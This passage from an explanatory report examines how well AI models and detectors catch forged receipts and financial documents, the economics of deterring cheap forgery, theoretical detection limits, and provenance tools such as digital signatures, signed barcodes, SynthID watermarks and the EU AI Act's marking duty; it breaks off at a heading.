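A model's explanation for flagging a receipt may persuade an expense auditor, especially if it is specific. If the model flags the digits in a total as too smooth, the auditor may look again and agree, because some digits in any phone photo look smooth. It is safer to rely on reasons the auditor can check independently, such as a wrong sum. A company could require at least one such reason before rejecting a claim, but it would then accept many forgeries that contain no contradiction.

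### New generators and real documents

FOX averaged an AUC of 97.4% on ordinary pictures from 14 generators that were absent from its training. Its AUC was lower on GPT-Image-2, at 90.7%. In a larger test that added 19 generators, it scored only 53.6% on one of them, FLUX.2 Klein, which is close to guessing. DeFake, an older and generally weaker detector, scored 86.5% on FLUX.2 Klein. The detectors tested on AIGDoc and DanceText were similarly uneven.

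The standard cut-off of 0.5 also worked badly on pictures from some generators. On those from Adobe's Firefly, FOX had an AUC of 90.0% but an accuracy of only 58.7%.

None of these tests used documents that had been submitted to a real lender, insurer or employer and later confirmed as genuine or forged. The forgeries came from researchers' software, image generators, volunteers or competitions. Real submissions would include bad scans, unusual but genuine documents, and forgeries by people who reuse methods that have worked before. A company could test a system by having it score incoming documents without acting on the scores, then checking a random sample with the issuers. This would also show how many honest customers the system would have flagged.

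### What happened with AI-written text

Models can also improve at detection without special training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 general models, using the same simple instructions for judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. The models also judged who had come up with the ideas, because people sometimes ask AI to rewrite their own work. The table shows results for a sample of 860 documents.

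| Model | Both answers right | Right about the writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 27% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 59% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 91% | 94% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |

In two years, general models went from barely better than guessing at detecting AI-written text to matching software built for the task. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI, the same share as Pangram, a leading commercial detector. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people, while Pangram flagged none. A Pangram employee co-wrote the study, but had little reason to exaggerate how well the company's competitors do.

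Accuracy closely followed the models' general ability, with a correlation of 0.94. If the same were true of images, a company could just wait for better models. The portrait study by Kim and colleagues gives some support for this. Accuracy on wholly generated documents could also rise with general ability, because a full page of layout, lettering and paper gives a model many places to find a mistake.

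### Why one digit is different

The texts that Desai and colleagues used averaged 751 words. Each word can reveal a little about the writer, and these weak clues add up over a whole text. A forger who changes $48 to $98 changes only one digit, which reveals nothing about the forger's writing style.

Even with text, the models did worst when AI had rewritten or edited a person's work. Claude Fable 5.2 detected AI use in 81% of these cases, compared with 96.5% when AI had written everything. One group of edits changed a median of only 2% of the words, and changing one digit on a 200-word receipt alters even less, 0.5%.

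A language model also receives every character of a text, but a vision-language model may receive a shrunken image, and better general ability can't restore the lost detail. Lin and colleagues trained three open models of different generations on forgeries in the ordinary way. Their average scores for locating forgeries were 0.225, 0.244 and 0.254, so the newer models were only slightly better. These were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest current models might improve more, particularly if they can zoom in on each field at full resolution.

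Some edits may leave no trace in the image at any resolution. Suppose someone changes a deposit in a bank's original PDF from $4,800 to $9,800, corrects every later balance, and submits a screenshot. If the font and spacing are exactly right, the screenshot would be identical to one from a customer who really had received $9,800, so no model could tell the two apart from the image alone.

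## How much is a verifier's accuracy worth when forgers adapt?

Claude Sonnet, the best verifier in *GPT4o-Receipt*, had a recall of 97.2% and a false positive rate of 7.0%. Even if an employer got the same rates on its own expense claims, whether it could act on a flag would depend on what share of those claims were forged. That share depends on the employer, because people forge more receipts when they can profit from it.

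### What a flag means

Take 10,000 receipts, of which 1%, or 100, are forgeries. The verifier flags 97 of the forgeries. It also flags 7% of the 9,900 genuine receipts, which is 693. Only 97 of the 790 flagged receipts are forgeries, or about 12%. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

Share of flags that are right = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

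| Base rate | Flagged receipts that are forgeries | Accepted receipts that are forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 12% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 61% | 0.3% |
| 76%, as in *GPT4o-Receipt* | 98% | 9% |

A flag is almost conclusive in the benchmark, but at a base rate of 1% it is wrong about seven times out of eight.

When forgeries are rare, the reliability of a flag depends more on a low false positive rate than on high recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 80.7% of the fakes in the same study but wrongly flagged just 2.3% of genuine receipts. At a 1% base rate, 26% of its flags would be right, about twice Claude's share. Grok 4 rejected nearly everything, so only 1.1% of its flags would be right, and a flag would give the employer almost no information.

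The false positive rate is also the less certain of Claude's two figures, because Zhang, Ren and colleagues had only 300 genuine receipts. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 10.0%. At a 1% base rate, that uncertainty alone means 9% to 18% of flags could be right. The employer would need a false positive rate of about 1% for half its flags to be right, and it would have to test thousands of genuine receipts to know whether it had reached that rate.

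False alarms also accumulate. If errors are independent, an employee who submits 25 genuine receipts a year has an 84% chance of having at least one flagged, so an employer can't punish people for a flag alone. Deterrence raises the share of flags that are false. If the verifier deters nine in ten forgers, the share of receipts that are forged falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and nearly 99% of the remaining flags are false.

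### When forging pays

Suppose a forged claim brings in B if it succeeds and costs c to make. The verifier catches it with probability d, and a forger who is caught gets nothing and pays a penalty F. The forger's average profit is (1 − d) × B − d × F − c, so forging pays if

d < (B − c) ÷ (B + F)

For a claim of $50, this gives the following catch rates.

| Cost of forging | Penalty | Catch rate needed to deter |
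|---|---|---|
| $40 | None | 20% |
| 1 cent | None | 99.98% |
| 1 cent | $500 | 9% |

An evening's work in an image editor costs roughly $40, while each edit in *AIForge-Doc* cost about one cent. At $40 per forgery, a verifier that caught one fake in five could make a $50 fraud unprofitable. At one cent, no verifier tested so far is accurate enough to do so unless forgers who are caught also face a penalty.

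The fall in price matters much less for large frauds. Even when a forgery cost $40, a verifier would have had to catch 99.6% of forgeries to deter someone seeking $10,000 from a lender, assuming no penalty for being caught. Cheap forgery therefore changes the incentives most for small claims, which verifiers have the least reason to check carefully.

#### Refusing and punishing

In the formula, the forger pays the penalty every time the verifier catches a forgery. In practice, an employer can refuse a claim because of a flag but needs better evidence to dismiss anyone. Suppose it refuses 97.2% of forged $50 claims and does nothing else. A forger still makes an average of $1.39 per claim after the one-cent cost. To remove that profit with a $500 penalty, the employer would need to prove and punish only about one forgery in 360.

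So a company can deter small frauds by investigating a few claims thoroughly, as long as the penalty is real and people know about it. The risk of losing a job can deter an employee, but someone who applies to an online lender under a stolen name may face no penalty. Without a penalty, deterrence requires a catch rate close to 100%, rather than the employer's 9%. The calculation also assumes that forgers know the catch rate and care only about the average result. Many probably misjudge the risk, and many others would not cheat however much they stood to gain.

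### Documents as costly signals

Economists have a more general account of why evidence loses value when it becomes cheap to produce. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analysed how employers learn about applicants from signals such as education. Anyone could send such a signal, but it is informative if sending it takes less money or effort for people who have the quality it is meant to show, so that only they find it worthwhile.

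A receipt used to work in a similar way. Someone who bought lunch got the receipt for nothing, while someone who didn't had to forge one. The condition for deterring forgery can be rearranged to show what has changed:

c + d × (B + F) ≥ B

The left side is what a forger expects to pay or lose, and the right side is what a successful forgery brings in. When c falls to a cent, detection and punishment have to replace almost all of what the work of forging used to cost.

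Job applications offer some evidence of what happens when written documents stop helping readers judge the people who send them. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a bid, here between $30 and $250. Before language models, tailoring a proposal to the job one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. After workers adopted the models, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. When the researchers simulated a market where proposals carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

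*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses data from the same platform. After the platform gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers turned instead to applicants' work histories, which are harder to improve quickly.

An AI-written cover letter isn't a forgery, so these studies are only an analogy. They do suggest that people who rely on a signal notice when it stops working and look for other evidence, though that evidence may be poor. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as a worker's reputation on the platform explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. An employer checking receipts may be able to use card records, which are better evidence of a purchase than the receipts.

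#### Removing the reason to forge

A company can also reduce B. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) worked out the best test for someone who must approve or reject applicants who can secretly falsify, at a cost, what the test measures. Their best tests set a stricter standard than the approver needs but sometimes approve people who fall short, so those people gain less from falsifying. They also find that detecting falsification improves the test by adding an implicit cost to falsifying.

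Similar reasoning supports a flat meal allowance for business travel. The employer pays some people who never bought lunch, but no one gains by forging a receipt.

### Repeated attempts

If a rejected claim carries no penalty, the forger can submit another one. The table shows the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, assuming the verifier's errors are independent. Claude's recall was about 86% in the *GPT4o-Receipt* recount that ignored arithmetic and 50.9% in *TextFake*.

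| Catch rate | One attempt | Three attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.2% | 3% | 8% | 51% |
| 86% | 14% | 36% | 98% |
| 50.9% | 49% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

At a 97.2% catch rate, a forger needs 36 attempts on average to succeed, which cost 36 cents in total. A forger who can keep trying until one $50 claim succeeds therefore makes $49.64 on average, compared with $1.39 from a single attempt. Unlimited attempts raise the forger's profit but don't change the catch rate at which forging stops being profitable.

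In practice, a verifier's errors are not independent. A verifier that detects wrong sums will probably reject every receipt from a forger who can't add, and a second copy of the same image will usually get the same verdict. If the 2.8% of missed forgeries all came from forgers whose method always worked, making 25 attempts would give a forger no better chance than making one. The chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeds is therefore between 3% and 51%, and nobody has measured it for receipts. Some of the variation is random, though. In the portrait study by Kim and colleagues, models changed their answers on about a quarter of the images.

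Correlation also has a disadvantage for the verifier, because a forger who finds a method that works once can expect it to keep working and can share it. The average recall then stops being relevant, because the forgeries that arrive are increasingly the kind the verifier misses. If recall fell to 20% while the false positive rate stayed at 7%, only about 3% of flags would be correct at a 1% base rate. The employer would see almost as many flags as before and might not notice the change.

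Forgers can learn faster if they can query the verifier. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that a few queries were enough for an evader to defeat most of the text detectors they tested. A submitter also controls the whole file and can design it to mislead the model. Recall measured on ordinary forgeries doesn't show how often the verifier would catch such files.

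A company can limit attempts by counting them per person instead of per file, and can withhold the score and detailed reason for each rejection. With three attempts instead of 25, the forger's best chance at a 97.2% catch rate falls from 51% to 8%. The limit works well for employees, who each have one identity. It works poorly for a lender if one person can apply under fifty names, or try fifty lenders that don't share information. Honest people also need attempts to resubmit blurred photographs, and they find it harder to correct a mistake without knowing the reason for a rejection.

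### A limit on every detector

A better verifier would improve all these figures, but only up to a limit that depends on how much forgeries differ from genuine documents. Sadasivan and colleagues measure that difference as the total variation distance, or TV. If we sort every possible receipt image into "flag" and "accept" in the way that best separates forgeries from genuine receipts, TV is the share of forgeries flagged minus the share of genuine receipts flagged. It is 0 if forged and genuine receipts are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

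No verifier can have a recall higher than its false positive rate plus TV. Adding up the area under that line for every false positive rate from 0 to 1 gives the highest possible AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about text, but the proof holds for any two groups of items, including documents.

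Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between forged and genuine receipts, but a verifier's test results give a minimum, because TV limits how well any verifier can tell them apart. Claude's results in *GPT4o-Receipt* imply a TV of at least 0.90 for that collection, although this includes incidental differences such as file format. TruFor's AUC of 0.751 in *AIForge-Doc* implies a TV of at least 0.29, and its AUC of 0.599 on edits by GPT-Image-2 implies at least 0.10.

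Low scores from today's verifiers don't show that detection is impossible. GPT-4o performed close to chance on the *AIForge-Doc* forgeries, but TruFor's result on the same documents shows that they contained usable evidence.

#### Do better generators reduce the difference?

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text will shrink as generators improve. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and found that the larger versions produced text closer to ordinary web text. This supports their argument, but Claude Fable 5.2 was still right about 94% of the texts in the study by Desai and colleagues, even though current models write far better than GPT-2. A more capable detector can evidently still find differences as generators improve, at least in whole texts.

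The evidence on images is less clear. *CoDA* (2026) reports that generated pictures still tend to have less even colour distributions than photographs, because a camera's processing smooths colours in ways that generators aren't designed to copy. *Beyond Artifacts* (2025) reports that newer generators produce images closer to real ones, so detectors trained on the output of older generators misplace the boundary between real and generated images.

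How well detectors work also depends on the type of image. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of generator on 19 collections of small images and then trained detectors on the results. Detectors did best on collections of medium complexity. Generators copied very simple images, such as handwritten digits, almost perfectly, and in very varied collections their mistakes were hard to distinguish from normal variety. Detectors also did better at higher resolution.

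A screenshot of a bank statement, with a plain background and a fixed font, seems simpler than a photograph of a crumpled receipt. That would fit the very poor results on tables in *TextRich*. But the comparison is only suggestive, because most of the images Aczel and colleagues used were only 32 pixels wide, and their strongest detector was nearly perfect on most collections.

### What a package of documents adds

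Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is too pessimistic if a verifier has several samples from the same source. For example, a thousand posts can reveal whether a social network account is a bot even though one post may not. If the samples are independent and the TV for a single item is above zero, the TV between two collections approaches 1 as they grow. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so if the single-item TV is ten times smaller, the verifier needs about a hundred times as many samples.

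In one experiment, giving a simple detector two texts instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores follow bell curves, doubling the evidence would normally raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so the way the pairs were built may have contributed to the gain.

Both results apply to a loan application. Suppose a weak verifier catches 20% of forged files and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones, and the lender rejects any package of 12 files with at least two flags.

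| Package of 12 files | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| All genuine | 2% |
| All forged, independent errors | 73% |
| All forged, the verifier flags either every file or none | 20% |
| One forged, 11 genuine | 6% |

If the verifier's errors are independent across the 12 files, checking the whole package can make a weak verifier fairly useful. But if the same person forged all 12 files with the same tool, the errors are likely to be related. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that more samples are needed when the samples depend on each other. A borrower who changes one payslip and leaves the other 11 files alone gives the lender only one forged sample.

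The reply works best against people who repeat the same fraud under one name. AppZen described an employee who submitted 45 fake receipts. This weak verifier would flag about nine of them, but only about one of an honest colleague's 45 receipts. The employer would have good reason to investigate, even though each flag alone is weak evidence.

A package can also contain contradictions that don't depend on statistical traces, like the mismatched identifiers the loan reviewers noticed. But Ren and colleagues point out that agreement between documents can't establish that they came from the issuer. A consistent package may be genuine or the work of a careful forger.

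### Edits that leave no trace

More samples don't help if the TV for each one is zero. Take again the employee who changes a receipt's date from Saturday to Monday, and suppose that the restaurant emailed the receipt and the employee submits a screenshot. The argument that no inspection can catch this has four steps:

1. The restaurant could have issued a receipt with exactly these contents to someone who ate there on Monday.
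2. The edit left no trace in the image that the employer received.
3. An honest employee could therefore have submitted an identical image.
4. A verifier that examines only the image has to treat the two employees alike, so it can't reject the forger without rejecting the honest one.

If a forged document looks exactly like a genuine one, only information from outside the document, such as a card record, can expose it. Aczel and colleagues prove that if forged and genuine items have identical distributions, no detector is more accurate than always guessing the more common kind. This is true however capable the verifier is, so it would hold for any future model.

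#### Could the issuer have produced it?

Many altered documents fail this condition because their figures contradict each other. A careful forger can find and correct such errors with the same models that employers use to check sums. Some requirements are harder to discover, such as the order in which a particular till numbers its receipts. An issuer can also keep forgers from meeting the condition by adding a code that only the issuer can compute.

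A receipt that could be genuine can still have features that are more common in forgeries. Suppose claims under $75 get automatic approval, and 40% of forged receipts are for $70 to $75, compared with 5% of genuine ones. An amount in that range is then some evidence of forgery. If 1% of all receipts are forged, about 7% of those in that range would be forgeries. This is a reason to look more closely at a claim, but it can't show which receipts are forged, and forgers can choose other amounts. The argument therefore rules out proof from the document alone, but it rules out suspicion only if forgers also match the distribution of values in genuine receipts.

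#### Does the edit leave no trace?

For photographs, this is usually false today. TruFor detected many of Gemini's edits, and wholly generated pictures still tend to have the uneven colours that *CoDA* describes. To leave no trace, a generator would have to reproduce the camera's noise, colour processing and compression exactly, and it may never do so. But a trace is only useful if it survives the upload form's compression and the verifier has learned to recognise it.

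A forged screenshot of a document that began as a computer file can be identical to a genuine one, because the same text, font and software produce the same pixels every time. A verifier that requires the original PDF has more to examine, including leftovers like the previous owner's name in the bookmarks, which the loan reviewers overlooked. That evidence depends on the forger's tool making mistakes, and a tool could avoid them by rewriting the whole file as the bank's software would have written it.

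Most forgeries are probably not this good, and a verifier that catches the careless ones is worth having. But forgers who get caught have a reason to correct their mistakes, and each new try costs them only a cent.

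## Can a document carry proof of its own origin?

An issuer can add a digital signature to a document, which is a number computed from the document's exact contents and a secret that only the issuer holds. A forger can correct a payslip's sums and match its font, but can't compute this number without the secret. A verifier can therefore check where the document came from without judging how it looks. A digital signature is unrelated to a picture of a handwritten signature, which anyone can copy.

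### How a digital signature works

Suppose a payroll company issues a payslip as a PDF that shows net pay of $4,800.

1. The company creates a pair of related keys, which are large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. Its software runs the file, apart from the space reserved for the signature, through a hash function. This turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, has about 10^77 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.
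3. The software uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, which it stores in the PDF.
4. A lender that receives the PDF computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature fits it.

RSA, a widely used method, does this with powers and remainders. The company's private key is d, and its public key is the pair n and e. If h is the hash, the signature s is the remainder when the company divides h^d by n. The lender accepts the signature if dividing s^e by n leaves a remainder of h.

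To illustrate the arithmetic with tiny keys, let n be 3,233, e be 17 and d be 2,753, and suppose the payslip's hash is 2,790. Dividing 2,790^2,753 by 3,233 leaves a remainder of 65, which is the signature. The lender divides 65^17 by 3,233 and gets a remainder of 2,790, which matches the hash.

Now the loan applicant changes $4,800 to $9,800. The altered file has a different hash, say 1,204, but the signature still gives 2,790, so the check fails. To pass the check, the applicant needs a new signature, a number whose 17th power leaves a remainder of 1,204. With a key this small, anyone could try all the candidates. A real RSA key has more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find the right number without the private key.

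The check also fails if someone changes a comma or saves the file in another format, so a failure doesn't show whether the change was dishonest. It does give the lender a reason to ask for the original file.

#### Whose key is it?

The applicant could also create a new pair of keys and sign the altered payslip with those. The signature check would then pass, but with the applicant's public key instead of the payroll company's. The lender therefore needs to know who owns the key.

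To identify the company that signed a payslip, a lender usually relies on a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular company. The lender's software has to check that it trusts this authority and that the authority hasn't withdrawn the certificate. Someone also has to check the company's name, because a valid signature from Harbour Payroll doesn't show that Harbor Payroll issued the payslip.

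#### What printing and photography remove

A printout of the signed payslip still shows $4,800 but lacks the signature, which exists only in the file. If the applicant photographs the printout, the lender receives a new, unsigned file and can't recompute the original hash from it. A screenshot of a PDF reader showing a valid signature doesn't prove the payslip's origin either, because anyone can fake that message.

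A vision-language model that receives a PDF as pictures of its pages has the same problem. It can't check the signature from the pictures, although an AI agent with access to the original file could run software to check it. A company that wants this proof has to accept original files and check them before its upload system converts them to images.

### Where issuers already sign documents

The EU's eIDAS regulation distinguishes an electronic signature, which a person makes, from an electronic seal, which an organisation makes. Both usually use the method described above. A qualified seal, the strongest kind, requires a certificate from an officially approved provider, and courts must then presume that the document is intact and came from the named organisation. The PAdES standard specifies how to put such signatures and seals in PDFs. But eIDAS doesn't require banks or employers to seal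 the statements and payslips they issue.

#### Signed barcodes

A signed barcode holds a document's main details and a digital signature for them, so the proof survives printing. France developed one called 2D-Doc because some public offices accepted printouts of electronic bills and tax notices and others didn't, according to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

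The code begins with a header that identifies the certificate authority, the certificate and the document type, as AIGCEV's *Le Cachet Electronique Visible* (2018) explains. The signed details and the signature follow. CFONB, a French banking standards body, describes how a bank or public office checks the code. Software reads the header, finds the authority in a directory, downloads the issuer's certificate and public key, and verifies the signature. The user then checks that the details are consistent.

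That last comparison is essential. Suppose the payslip has a code containing the employee's name, the employer and the net pay, and the applicant changes only the printed pay, from $4,800 to $9,800. The code still contains $4,800 and passes the signature check, so a lender that checks only the signature would miss the forgery. The code also can't protect details it doesn't contain, such as hours worked.

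A photograph of a signed barcode works as well as the original as long as a scanner can read the squares. This makes uploads convenient, but anyone who obtains a genuine document can also copy the code, so the lender has to check that the name in the code is the applicant's.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards, specifies a similar code, called a visible digital seal, for visas and other travel documents that have no chip.

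#### Chips and credentials on phones

Many passports have a chip that stores the holder's name, photograph and other details. The issuing state signs the hashes of these details, so a border officer, or a bank's phone app with a chip reader, can detect any change to them. Someone could still copy all the signed data to another chip. To guard against this, many chips also hold a private key that nobody can read out. The chip reader sends a random number, and only a chip with the right key can return the correct answer.

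This is much stronger evidence than a photograph of the passport, which contains nothing from the chip. The bank still has to check that the customer is the person in the signed photograph, because a thief can present a stolen passport with a valid chip.

A mobile driving licence works in a similar way but can also protect privacy. The issuer adds a random number to each field, hashes the fields separately and signs the list of hashes. The holder can then reveal one field, such as "over 21", and its random number. The verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it is in the signed list. The random numbers prevent anyone from working out the hidden fields by hashing every possible birth date. The phone also signs each exchange with its own key, so a copy of the data won't pass verification without the phone.

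Verifiable credentials apply the same idea to other claims, such as that someone holds a degree or a job. EU law also provides for Digital Identity Wallets, phone apps where people can keep credentials from different issuers.

| Proof | What the verifier needs | Does a photo or screenshot carry the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed or sealed PDF | The original file | No |
| Signed barcode | A readable image of the code | Yes, for the details in the code |
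| Passport chip | The passport and a chip reader | No |
| Mobile licence or similar credential | A response from the holder's phone | No |

All of these establish origin and integrity, but not truth, so a shell company can still sign a false invoice.

### Marks that AI tools leave

Developers of image generators mark the images their tools produce. They use two main methods, often together.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for signed metadata called content credentials. A tool that makes or edits an image can attach a record of what it did, a hash of the image and a digital signature. The signature is as hard to forge as the payroll company's, but it is evidence that a certain tool made the picture, not that a certain bank issued the statement. Some cameras also attach content credentials, which can show that a photograph is unaltered but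 not that a receipt in it is genuine, since the camera will also sign a photograph of a forged receipt.

Content credentials stored in metadata are easy to lose. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) notes that websites and software often strip metadata by accident and that anyone can remove it deliberately. A screenshot is a new image, so it doesn't include the original file's metadata.

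#### How SynthID works

SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, instead puts a watermark in the pixels. After a generator makes an image, a neural network called an encoder makes small changes to it that people can't see. A second network, the decoder, scores how strongly an image shows the watermark. The watermark doesn't depend on metadata, and *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as designed to survive cropping, compression and screenshots.

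Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs, applying 30 kinds of change first at random strengths and then at the most severe setting. They set the cut-off so that the decoder wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked images under the severe changes. The table shows how many marked images SynthID-O detected, compared with WAM, the best competing watermark overall.

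| Changes | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All kinds, most severe | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Image quality only, most severe | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| Spatial changes only, most severe | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several changes combined, most severe | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Compression presumably counts as a change in quality and cropping as a spatial change, so both seem to do little damage. These results include no separate figure for screenshots, though a screenshot mostly resizes and recompresses an image.

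This result is much better than any detector has achieved on unmarked forgeries, but it comes from Google's test of its own product, and the test used photographs instead of documents. A bank statement is mostly plain white, which probably leaves fewer places to hide a watermark. The changes tested were also ones that happen in everyday use, and someone trying to remove the watermark might do more damage. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

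Editing a single field also leaves little room for a watermark. In *AIForge-Doc*, the rest of each document stayed exactly the same after a model changed one field, so any watermark could cover only about 1% of the image. Gowal and colleagues tested fully marked images and leave partial watermarks to future work.

#### Who can read the marks

In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can check a file for SynthID watermarks. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, adds that support for Apple is coming and that people could already check images through Gemini or OpenAI's website.

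An auditor could use the site to check a suspicious receipt, but a company couldn't use it to screen every receipt because Google limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checking. The site accepts 11 image formats but not PDFs. It deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours, so a lender would have to decide whether it is allowed to send a customer's bank statement there.

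A positive result means an AI tool probably made or edited the image. That doesn't prove fraud, because an honest employee may have used one to brighten a dark photograph. Rijo also reports Google's warning that the detector can, very rarely, find a watermark in an image that never had one.

### What a missing mark means

If the site finds no watermark, the image may be a genuine photograph or may come from a generator that the site doesn't cover. Researchers made many of the forgeries in earlier tests with Seedream, Qwen-Image-Edit and Ideogram, which come from companies that aren't among the four. Someone who changes a receipt in Paint, or edits a PDF's native file with ordinary software, leaves no AI watermark.

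Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 receipts are forged. Suppose also that the detector wrongly finds a watermark in 0.1% of the genuine receipts, or about 10, and that no honest employee has used an AI editor. The value of the check then depends on how many forgeries carry a readable watermark.

| Forgeries with a readable watermark | Marked receipts that are forgeries | Unmarked receipts that are forgeries |
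|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.95% |
| None | 0% | 1% |

In the first row, the check is useful because it finds half the forgeries with few false alarms. But as forgers switch tools, an unmarked receipt becomes almost as likely to be forged as one that nobody has checked. A lender could sensibly investigate a document because it has a watermark, but shouldn't treat a missing watermark as evidence that a document is genuine.

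A valid issuer signature remains useful as image generators improve, because a better generator doesn't give a forger the issuer's private key. A missing signature means little unless the issuer is known to sign every document. If a bank signs every statement, an unsigned one in its name is suspicious, or at least not the original file.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate images, text, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read and to make a means of detection available. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the duty applies from 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and from 2 December to older ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect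 Today*).

Providers can choose metadata, watermarks or other techniques, alone or in combination, as long as the result is effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Reed Smith, another law firm, describes a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show that they comply.

The duty would cover many forged documents, but not all. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) exempt standard editing, such as minor cropping, sharpening and noise reduction, but not changes that affect an image's meaning. Turning $48 into $98 changes a receipt's meaning, so an image editor that did this would apparently have to mark the result. The guidelines also exclude source code and short sequences of numbers, so if an AI agent supplies only the new figure, or a script that inserts it into a PDF, its provider may not have to mark anything.

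Open-source software leaves a larger gap. The duty applies to providers of complete AI systems, even open-source ones, but not to developers who publish only a model for others to build on. The Commission only encourages those developers to build in marking. A forger who runs a published model at home could therefore make unmarked images, possibly without any provider breaking the law.

Until a common standard emerges, providers can also rely on their own detection tools, so a lender might have to check a file with several tools.

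Watermarks in text are unlikely to help with receipts. OpenAI is reportedly preparing invisible watermarks for ChatGPT's text in the EU (ICTjournal, *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA*, 2026), and there are reportedly similar plans for Anthropic's Claude (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, 2026). Text watermarks typically work by slightly favouring some words over others where several would fit. A receipt leaves little room for this because it has few words and the forger has already decided the amounts.

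The Commission points out that the duty concerns how the content was made, not who made it. This is the main limitation for a verifier. If a payroll company uses AI to design its payslips, a genuine payslip could have an AI mark, while a forgery made by hand would have none.

### Why most documents still have no signature

Digital signatures are decades old, and signing a file costs almost nothing once a system is in place. But the issuer has to set up that system and protect the keys, while most of the benefit goes to the lenders and employers who receive the documents.

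Even with government support, 2D-Doc has spread unevenly. A state agency designed it in 2012, and by February 2025 it covered bank details, income documents, and water, power and phone bills. It didn't cover property-tax notices, according to *Extension du dispositif 2D-DOC à l'avis de taxe foncière*, a question to the French government from Morel, a member of parliament. Morel wanted the code on those notices because swindlers pose as landlords. Landlords can use 2D-Doc to check a tenant's documents, but tenants have no equivalent way to check that a landlord owns the property.

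Adoption can be much faster when people need a signed document for something important. In July 2021 the EU launched its Digital COVID Certificate, a signed barcode showing vaccination, a test result or recovery. By December 2022 member states had issued more than 2 billion certificates, and 51 countries outside the EU had joined the system. But governments controlled the issuing of certificates and set many of the rules about who had to show one. No one has comparable control over restaurants and the companies that reimburse diners.

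According to CFONB, French banks could issue documents with 2D-Doc codes and are interested in receiving payslips and proofs of address that have them. A large bank that asked for signed payslips could give payroll companies a commercial reason to provide them.

#### Stolen keys and false documents

Someone who steals a payroll company's private key can sign any number of forged payslips, and every one will pass the check. The company can ask the certificate authority to withdraw its certificate, but only after it discovers the theft. Withdrawal also casts doubt on genuine payslips signed with the same key, unless a trusted timestamp shows that the company signed them before the theft. Careful issuers keep their keys in hardware that signs documents without revealing the key.

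That hardware doesn't stop a dishonest employee with access to the payroll system from entering a false salary and letting the system sign it. Verifiers may be less likely to question a signed document, so an issuer's internal controls matter more once it starts signing.

#### Privacy

An applicant who shares a PDF signed as a whole has to reveal everything in it, because blacking out a tax number or a deduction for union dues invalidates the signature. The mobile licence's separate hashes solve this problem, but issuers would have to adopt that format for payslips and bank statements.

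Signatures also make leaks more damaging, because anyone who finds a signed bank statement online can verify that it is genuine. If the verifier has to contact the issuer's server during each check, the issuer may also learn where its customers are applying for loans. Verifiers can largely avoid this disclosure by downloading public keys and lists of withdrawn certificates in advance.

#### People whose issuers don't sign

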